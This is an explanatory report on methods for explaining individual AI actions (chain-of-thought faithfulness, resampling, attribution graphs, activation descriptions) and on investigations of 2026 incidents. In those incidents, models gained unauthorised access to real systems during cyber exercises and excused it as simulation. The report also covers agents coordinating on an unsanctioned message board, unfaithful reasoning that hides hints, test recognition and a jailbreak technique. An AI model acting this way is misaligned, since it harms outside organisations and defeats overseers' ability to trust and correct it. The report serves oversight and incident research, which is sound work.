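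A language model's actions are harder to explain than a credit score. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (unrelated to token causation). It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats. An agent that deletes a file may have written thousands of tokens of reasoning first, and any of them could have affected what it did. If someone had run the agent again, it might not have deleted the file.

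### Reading the chain of thought

The easiest way to look for the reason behind a model's action is to read its chain of thought, the text it wrote before it acted. To test how far to trust that text, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer (A). If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

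In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so greater length was not a sign of faithfulness. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Newer models vary widely in how often they mention a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models least often mentioned hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints about what the user thought (53.9%). The second result is a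 problem for overseers because language models commonly tell users what they want to hear.

These rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Young ran three automated classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

An auditor who sees only a model's final answers, and not its reasoning text, will miss most signs of the hint. *Lie to Me* and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) both report that a keyword search found such signs in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and leave it out of their answers. But a keyword search also counts passages that mention a hint without admitting that it made a difference, and a final answer is usually too short to mention everything.

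A chain of thought may also come after the decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that probed models' activations. The study found that some models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning as if they were still working it out.

Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring even if it is not fully faithful. This is reasonable for a monitor that reads thousands of records, because a clue that appears in half the bad ones will still expose a dangerous tendency. It is less help to someone who has to explain one action and can't tell which half its record belongs to. Late in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* both reported signs that written reasoning is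 becoming less informative about what models do.

### Running the model again

Resampling tests a suspected cause by changing it. Investigators take the record up to a chosen point, run the model from there many times, and count how often it takes the action. Then they change one thing and repeat the runs. The experiments with hints are a simple version, and they don't require researchers to believe anything the model wrote. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out that the model's answer without the hint lets researchers label each individual case by whether the model relied on the hint.

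*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a model with the same hidden objective as the one in the auditing game, which was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Asked for the top law schools, the model listed five and then advised the user to call 911 if they ever witnessed a crime. The researchers resampled the response 50 times from the end of the list. The model mentioned 911 in 42% of runs and urged the user to vote, which reward models supposedly also rate highly, in 56%. So it was almost certain to add some irrelevant civic advice, but whether that advice concerned 911 was largely chance.

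The researchers then suppressed the features connected with reward models' supposed preferences and ran the model again. It mentioned 911 in 6% of runs and voting in none. These figures also support a conclusion about single cases. If a model takes an action in a share p₁ of normal runs and a share p₀ of runs with some factor removed, the share of its actions that depended on the factor is at least

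(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here the two kinds of advice together fell from 98% to 6%. At most 6 of every 98 such remarks would have appeared anyway, so at least 92, or about 94%, depended on the suppressed features, assuming that suppressing them had no other relevant effect. With only 50 runs, a rate of 42% could easily be 14 points too high or too low by chance.

Investigators can also restart a model from several points in its response to find out when it became committed to an action. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, a user got Claude 3.5 Haiku to spell out "bomb" from the initials of other words and asked how to make one. After its opening phrase, the model had about a 5% chance of starting to refuse. A little later, it avoided giving details in about 30% of completions. But once it had named an ingredient, it almost always continued to the end of the sentence or clause. The researchers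 suspected that starting a new sentence made a refusal more likely, so they told the model not to use punctuation, and the jailbreak worked somewhat better.

Investigators can alter a model's chain of thought to see whether its answers depend on it. Young describes work in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

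Resampling can refute an obvious explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written entirely in English. One such message mentioned vodka, the apparent cause, but the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

To use resampling, investigators have to think of the right thing to change, and the champagne experiment didn't show what to try next. They can also miss a cause that has a backup, as a but-for test did in the case of Alice and the bank. And they can't always reproduce the action. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after showing it a line of code that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The result changed with small details of the prompt and of how the computer did the arithmetic, and the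 researchers couldn't reproduce it through the service that Anthropic's customers use. An outside auditor who reran the test as a customer might have concluded that the model never behaved this way.

### Attribution graphs

Resampling can show that something mattered without showing how. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a model from one prompt to one token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin with a replacement model, in which features that people can often label stand in for the original neurons. Like the features of a sparse autoencoder, only a few are active at a time. But these features learn to predict what the neurons will do with their input, whereas an autoencoder copies activations. For layer l, the replacement computes

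aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ) and ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the information entering the layer, aₗ is the list of feature activations, and ŷₗ is the approximation of the neurons' output. E and D are tables of numbers learned in training, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The second formula lets a feature in an early layer contribute to every later one, which shortens the chains of features people must follow. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

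The replacement model is a poor substitute on its own. For a small language model with 18 layers, the best version chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt they study. They add any difference between its results and the original's as an unexplained "error node". They also keep the model's attention to earlier parts of the text exactly as it was in the original run.

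The corrected version is made to give the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. The correction also applies to only one prompt. Like the simple model that LIME fits around one applicant, the corrected version may be badly wrong about other cases.

Once the researchers have fixed the attention, the features' effects on one another simply add up. Each arrow in the graph has the value

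activation of the first feature × weight of its connection to the second

If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature. The sum of all contributions determines whether the "Austin" feature becomes active. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these contributions, so a program removes the parts with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones together.

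When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. To test whether the answer depended on the step through Texas, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", they would have had to reject the idea that the step through Texas mattered.

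Attribution graphs can also expose an unfaithful chain of thought. The researchers gave the model a problem that involved finding the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate, and multiplying the result by 5. They told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine came to 0.8. According to the graph, it had found this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working changed to match. But when it had to find the square root of 0.64, which it could do, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

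Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An investigator who has to explain a particular action can't move on to another prompt when the graph is uninformative, as a researcher can.

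The method has three main weaknesses. The first is that the graph does not explain why the model attends to some parts of the text and not others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The graph showed that the model answered (B) because a feature for text following "(B)" was active, but not how the model identified the date beside (B) as correct.

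Error nodes can also hide the important steps. When a request for malicious software was disguised with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes in the graph at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

The third weakness may matter most after an incident, when people often want to know why a safeguard failed. A graph normally includes only active features, so it can't show that a feature caused the failure by staying inactive. The graph of the bomb request didn't show why Claude 3.5 Haiku hadn't refused immediately. Lindsey and colleagues found a likely reason by comparing it with the graph of an ordinary version of the request, which the model refused. A feature for making a bomb was active in the ordinary version but not at the corresponding point in the trick version. When they activated the feature by hand in the trick version,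 the model could refuse immediately.

Even where a graph looks clear, its long chains are less reliable than its short ones. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the corrected replacement model and the original model, the effects in the two were fairly similar one layer later but diverged significantly over further layers. A trained person can often see the overall picture in one or two hours, but this covers only a single token and doesn't include the experiments to confirm it.

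### Putting activations into words

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which produce descriptions in ordinary English. They make two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn an activation (here, the whole list of numbers at one point in a text) into a short passage of words. The other sees only that passage and tries to rebuild the numbers. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and measure success by

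score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

The score is 0 if the description doesn't help reconstruct the activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The autoencoders for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The idea is that a good reconstruction requires a description that preserves much of the information in the activation.

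The descriptions can be connected to what a model does. Opus 4.6 rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", and descriptions from the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. The model then stopped writing "rabbit" and mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

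Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. For the Russian replies, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model answered, and even before the word "vodka". This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's native language. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Explaining a few odd replies thus led them to a fault in the training data that could have affected many other replies.

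In another test, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive anyone.

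The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did not, and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a popular programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model never voiced any suspicion in the destructive coding test.

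These percentages are useful mainly for comparing one test with another. The researchers sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if even one description mentioned a test, so sampling more points would probably have raised the rates. The method also missed cases, since it flagged fewer responses in the blackmail scenario than reading the model's written reasoning did. But making the prompts more realistic had the expected effect, and the rate of apparent recognition fell or stayed the same on all eleven rewritten tests.

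On an auditing benchmark based on the hidden-objective game, AI agents with the new tool found the objective 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. The tool helped agents see what the model's odd habits had in common, but it didn't help them find significantly more of those habits. The result also depended on which layer of the network was used. Autoencoders trained on a layer near the middle produced references to reward models, while those trained on a later layer produced references to individual habits but not to the reason for them.

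The main danger is invented detail. One description of the activations from the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean royal records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Investigators can catch these mistakes by reading the original text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was planning that way.

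Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for general themes, especially ones that recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. They also deleted one claim at a time to see whether the reconstruction got worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. A good overall score doesn't show this either, because one accurate sentence may account for most of the score.

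Another reason for caution is that a description that sounds like someone's private thoughts may owe some of its style to early training. Without preparation, the first copy of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers started by training it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model reading each text would be thinking about. The first copy therefore learned from plausible guesses before anyone rewarded it for accuracy, and the researchers accept that this introduced unknown biases.

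The method also requires a lot of computation. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so covering every token of a record longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Investigators of a long task therefore have to choose which parts of the record to examine.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a cheaper way to read an activation, and it gives a list of words instead of a description. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. For each layer l, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations would affect the last layer, at the same token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

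Jₗ = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer l, token t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by Jₗ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the high-scoring tokens included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

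Because Jₗ is an average over many prompts, the lens uses knowledge of the whole model to interpret a single case. A word on the list shows what the activation would usually lead to, which may not be what it did this time. Researchers can test the word's role by removing the corresponding direction. In some safety tests the list included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those directions could make the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before.

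The lens works best for concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. In October 2026 Anthropic described preliminary work on an improved version, the J++ lens, which found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Which methods can an outsider use?

| Method | What it shows about one action | Access needed | How to check it |
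|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | What the model wrote before it acted | The full reasoning, not only the final answer | Change the stated reason and run the model again |
| Resampling | Whether a change to the record makes the action more or less likely | The full record and the same version of the model | Repeat with more runs and with other changes |
| Attribution graph | Some of the steps that led to one token | Weights, activations and a trained replacement model | Suppress or swap features in the original model |
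| Natural language autoencoder | A description of the activation at one point, which may include invented details | Activations and two specially trained copies of the model | Look for recurring themes, edit the description and steer the model, or use another method |
| Jacobian lens | Words that the activation tends to make the model say | Weights and activations | Remove or swap the words' directions and run the model again |

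Nearly all the checks involve changing something and running the model again. An outsider who has the record and can run the same version of the model can do this by altering the text. Altering a frontier model's activations usually requires the provider's help.

### Reasons for a refused borrower

Suppose a lender replaces its three-term formula with a language model that reads the whole application, including bank statements and a covering letter, and decides whether to lend. The model refuses applicant B and writes that B's income is too low and card use too high. American law requires reasons that accurately describe what the lender considered, and the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". When a hint changed their answer, the models tested mentioned it in 25% to 90% of cases, so the lender can't safely copy the model's reasons into its letter to B.

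Resampling would be a better basis. Suppose the lender runs the model 200 times on B's application and it refuses 180 times. If only the postcode is changed, it refuses 60 times out of 200. By the formula above, at least two-thirds of the original refusals depended on the postcode ((0.9 − 0.3) ÷ 0.9), so the lender should tell B that the postcode mattered. The test takes little compute, and a regulator could repeat it with the same model.

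The lender would still have to think of testing the postcode. Other details, such as the shops named in a bank statement, might also indicate where B lives, so changing only the postcode could understate the effect of B's address. Finding all the main reasons for the decision would take many such tests, including tests of combinations. B could also fairly object that the model approved the unchanged application in 20 of the 200 runs. The lender could switch off the randomness, but the decision might then depend on a trivial detail of wording.

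The lender could use tools that look inside the model to decide what to test. If a description of the activations mentioned B's neighbourhood, the lender would have good reason to vary the address, but it shouldn't put the description in the letter, because that detail might be invented. An attribution graph could show how the postcode contributed to the word "refuse", if B's application were one for which the method works. The graph would be less useful if the model had written several pages of reasoning first.

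B can't be sure from any of these methods that the letter includes every important reason. With resampling, the lender can reliably say how a particular change, such as a different postcode or a higher income, would affect the decision, and the CJEU has suggested that this may sometimes be enough. The lender could avoid most of the difficulty by using the language model only to find B's income and card use in the documents and letting the formula decide. B could then check the two figures against the bank statements and work out the score by hand.

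## What must investigators find out after an AI incident?

After an AI system causes harm or nearly does, investigators need to know what happened, why the system did it this time, and whether it or a similar system will do it again. Good records can establish what happened, but investigators need an explanation of the individual decision to say why, and an understanding of the whole model to predict a repeat. A developer can get one of these questions right and another wrong, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it gave a mostly accurate account of what its models had done but misjudged why.

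### From one crash to every aircraft of the type

Aviation investigators have long experience of tracing single events to general faults. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, accident investigations exist only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

The Boeing 737's rudder is a good example. In March 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled over and crashed at Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked out how the aircraft had moved but could not determine why. In September 1994 a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in a similar way, killing 132 people. In June 1996 an Eastwind Airlines 737 also rolled unexpectedly, but its pilots regained control and landed, so investigators had a crew to interview and an intact aircraft to examine.

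Investigators then chilled the valve that had controlled the USAir aircraft's rudder and pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it, and the valve jammed. Further work showed that such a jam could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that this had most likely caused the USAir crash, and it later gave the same explanation for the United crash. The Federal Aviation Administration ordered a redesigned rudder control for every 737, because they all shared the design. The investigation took years partly because neither crashed aircraft's flight recorder had stored the rudder's position.

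Investigators of AI incidents have some advantages over the NTSB. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so all copies share any weakness found in one, and investigators can run the model again from any point in its record. But airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months, so investigators must also find out whether the next model has the same weakness.

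### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth in September. In each, a configuration error let a Claude model reach the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise, and the model gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task, and an aligned model acts as its developers intend. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, and in their chains of thought the models often described the systems they reached as part of a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had made an arguably reasonable mistake.

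The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the models had made an honest mistake, Anthropic could have solved most of the problem by sealing its test environments. If they were inclined to explain away signs of real harm, they might do so in other settings too.

Anthropic soon changed its view. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as alignment issues, alongside the security failure. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and accepted that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was their own statements.

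Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. *Model Incrimination* proposes reading the chain of thought for possible causes, then testing them by changing the model's environment. Because nobody can look up the true reason for an action, the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments. Anthropic's second review used much the same method.

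### What did each method add?

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model. Anthropic's researchers began by reading its chain of thought more closely. The model clearly treated evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address whether the internet was real.

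The researchers then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model that knew nothing else about the task. These copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise such evidence, so something in the context of the task led it to a different reading. Part of the difference may come from reasonable trust in the instructions rather than dishonesty, because the separate copies had not seen Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access.

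Questioning the model gave a more worrying result. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its harmful plan, it said they might in up to about 88% of answers. Later the figure fell close to zero, even though there was more evidence by then that the internet was real. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read (27% of answers, compared with 13%). But small changes in wording altered the answers, so the exact percentages mean little.

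The researchers tested the July explanation more directly by resampling. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the internet was fake, signs that it was real should have held the model back. The researchers added such signs just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the action in about 45% of runs either way. It held back only when a line in the record stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. In those runs, it never continued by the original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

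These results are partly consistent with the July explanation, since the model did stop when it was certain of real harm. But it was willing to go ahead when it had good reason to suspect such harm, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

Another experiment suggests why the model kept going. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent actions create a kind of momentum that outweighs an instruction.

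The researchers also examined the model's activations. In 234 actions the chain of thought explicitly referred to a simulation, and for 44 of these (19%) a natural language autoencoder's description indicated that something was real. Another tool found traces of words such as "probably" slightly more often than in comparable text, at 11.6% of positions against 8.2%. Anthropic wrote that these analyses "weakly suggested" a mismatch between what the model stated and its internal state. It did not treat them as decisive, because such descriptions can include invented details. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may also just summarise a text in which the model argues that it can continue.

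Anthropic could probably have reached its September conclusion without studying activations. The experiments with altered records did most to overturn the July reading, because they didn't depend on the model's account of itself. Surprisingly, given the July reading, Anthropic's researchers say they trust the chain of thought and the model's answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. The experiments have weaknesses too. In longer runs, another Claude model had to simulate the replies from the outside world, and where a record already contained harmful behaviour, the model being tested may partly have been continuing it.

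The written reasoning can also mislead automatic monitors. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews records after the event, and it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Similar actions, different causes

Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real organisation, but for a different reason. It described the target as real in its chain of thought and assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged access. It acted against the target in about two-thirds of runs, whether or not it saw a record showing that the target was a long-established business. When the target system displayed a notice that access was forbidden, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading data. A direct instruction reduced the rate to zero.

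The remedies therefore differ. Teaching a model to recognise the real internet would not have helped Opus 4.7, which had already recognised it. It needed to check whether it had permission. An incident database that recorded only outcomes would have put the two cases in the same category.

The third incident shows how little a single run can reveal about a model's tendencies. An internal research model recognised that it had reached a real company and stopped without prompting. In July Anthropic had found this encouraging and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when its researchers resampled the model from that point in the incident, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

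How much comfort to take from that figure depends on how the model's decisions are related. If each group of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within a hundred actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If a run that continues once is likely to continue every time, the chance could stay near 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Will it happen again?

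Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of test runs for other incidents. That search missed a set of runs with internet access, and the company found the fourth incident among them while collecting records for an outside investigator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

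That is reassuring only if the search rarely misses an incident. If it misses a share m of them, the chance that it finds all four known ones is

(1 − m)⁴

A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so this check can rule out only a very poor search. The check was also easy to pass, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like. The first scan would have missed reckless behaviour in a run with no sign of internet access.

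Old records can't show what a model would do in a new situation, so the researchers also built simulated versions of the incidents. They gave models hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
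| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Mythos 5 was clearly worse than the rest. The newest models did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which is evidence against the July suggestion that more advanced models respond more appropriately.

The percentages are a poor guide to the risk in ordinary use, because the AI system that ran the tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The newer models also did severe harm only after describing the environment as a simulation, which it was. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly detects a test may be harmless in the real world, but Mythos 5 had previously described a real environment as a simulation.

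Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, but its own tests give some reason for doubt. It gave models simulated software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing a boundary of the test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Looking for the cause in training

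Anthropic found no single root cause for the fault. If it had traced the fault to one part of the training, it could have checked whether later models had received the same training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes across several models, but they did not become more common during training, so the training did not obviously reward them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying it was in a simulation. In some of these episodes, flaws in the task had made the intended solution unavailable.

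Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 does look like a contributing cause. One version had been trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, and the other had not. Anthropic chose the version without the exercises, which employees found more usable and whose safety results were only slightly worse. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake and likely made the model worse.

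Its researchers tested this by taking a copy of the model saved partway through training and continuing the training with more exercises of this kind. They then scored the result for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The median score was 2, compared with 4 for the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had chosen. This is causal evidence, which is much stronger than the observation that newer models behave better. But the new set of exercises was broader than the one Anthropic had left out, so the experiment can't show exactly how much difference the original set would have made.

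Aviation reports also list contributing factors when no single cause explains an accident. In these incidents, they include a misconfigured test environment, instructions that set no limits on where to search, and a model that tended to keep going. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. A separate incident in Britain shows why Anthropic had to look beyond isolation.

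### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 was responsible for the most severe case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

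AISI had connected the model to the internet on purpose, so a misconfigured connection can't explain both sets of incidents. The common factor was more likely the model's behaviour, just as the similar crashes led investigators to the 737's rudder. The Record reports that AISI did accept that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree". AISI also looked for earlier cases, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

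Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This behaviour is harder to explain as an honest mistake than the behaviour in Anthropic's September results, where the model usually held back when told outright that the system was real.

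Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The fault therefore seems to affect a wider class of models. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a test. Otherwise evaluators could excuse almost anything a model did in a simulation.

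Anthropic and AISI both published their reviews on 23 October, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may be better at recognising tests. The results in the table above fit either explanation, but only the training explanation gives reason to expect the improvement to carry over to real use.

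### Who should investigate?

A company that investigates its own model has an interest in a reassuring answer, and it decides which records to search. Anthropic corrected its mistake within weeks, but nobody outside the company could have, because only Anthropic had the evidence.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed in July 2026 that independent researchers lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wants answered. Some concern the event, such as which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive anyone. Others concern the model, including whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and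 whether the developer's planned fix would work.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like investigators to be able to retrain models without parts of the data. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

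Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR's investigators may see transcripts from outside the incident periods, and employees may share confidential information with them. In late November, METR's list of updates did not include a report on the incidents.

In another case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined how the agents had coordinated for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice, starting in late May.

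Jackson and Ford called the limits of that investigation "terrifying". Critics complained that its terms covered only a single week in July and a fixed list of questions, and left out how the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Such an investigation can describe what happened very well, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the next model will do the same.

### What do incident rules require?

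Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk systems. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully discriminated could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

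Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Article 73 does not specify how deep the investigation must go or expressly require the provider to trace the fault to its origin in training. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules raises the same doubts about Article 73 as about Article 86, which is in the same chapter.

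Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, agree to report more. They can use the code to show that they meet the Act's duties for the most capable models. They agree to report the chain of events, the harm and the model involved, along with related patterns from their monitoring, such as near misses. They also agree to provide a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards. These duties correspond fairly closely to the three questions. The factors behind an output could include the model's training, though the code does not state this explicitly.

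California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they don't have to explain its cause. They must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, and say whether they were using the model internally.

| Rule | First report due | Must the report or investigation cover why it happened? | Must it cover whether it could happen again? |
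|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or sooner for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and widespread infringements | Partly, through a duty to investigate | Partly, through a risk assessment and corrective action |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, through a root cause analysis | Partly, through related patterns and near misses |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | No |

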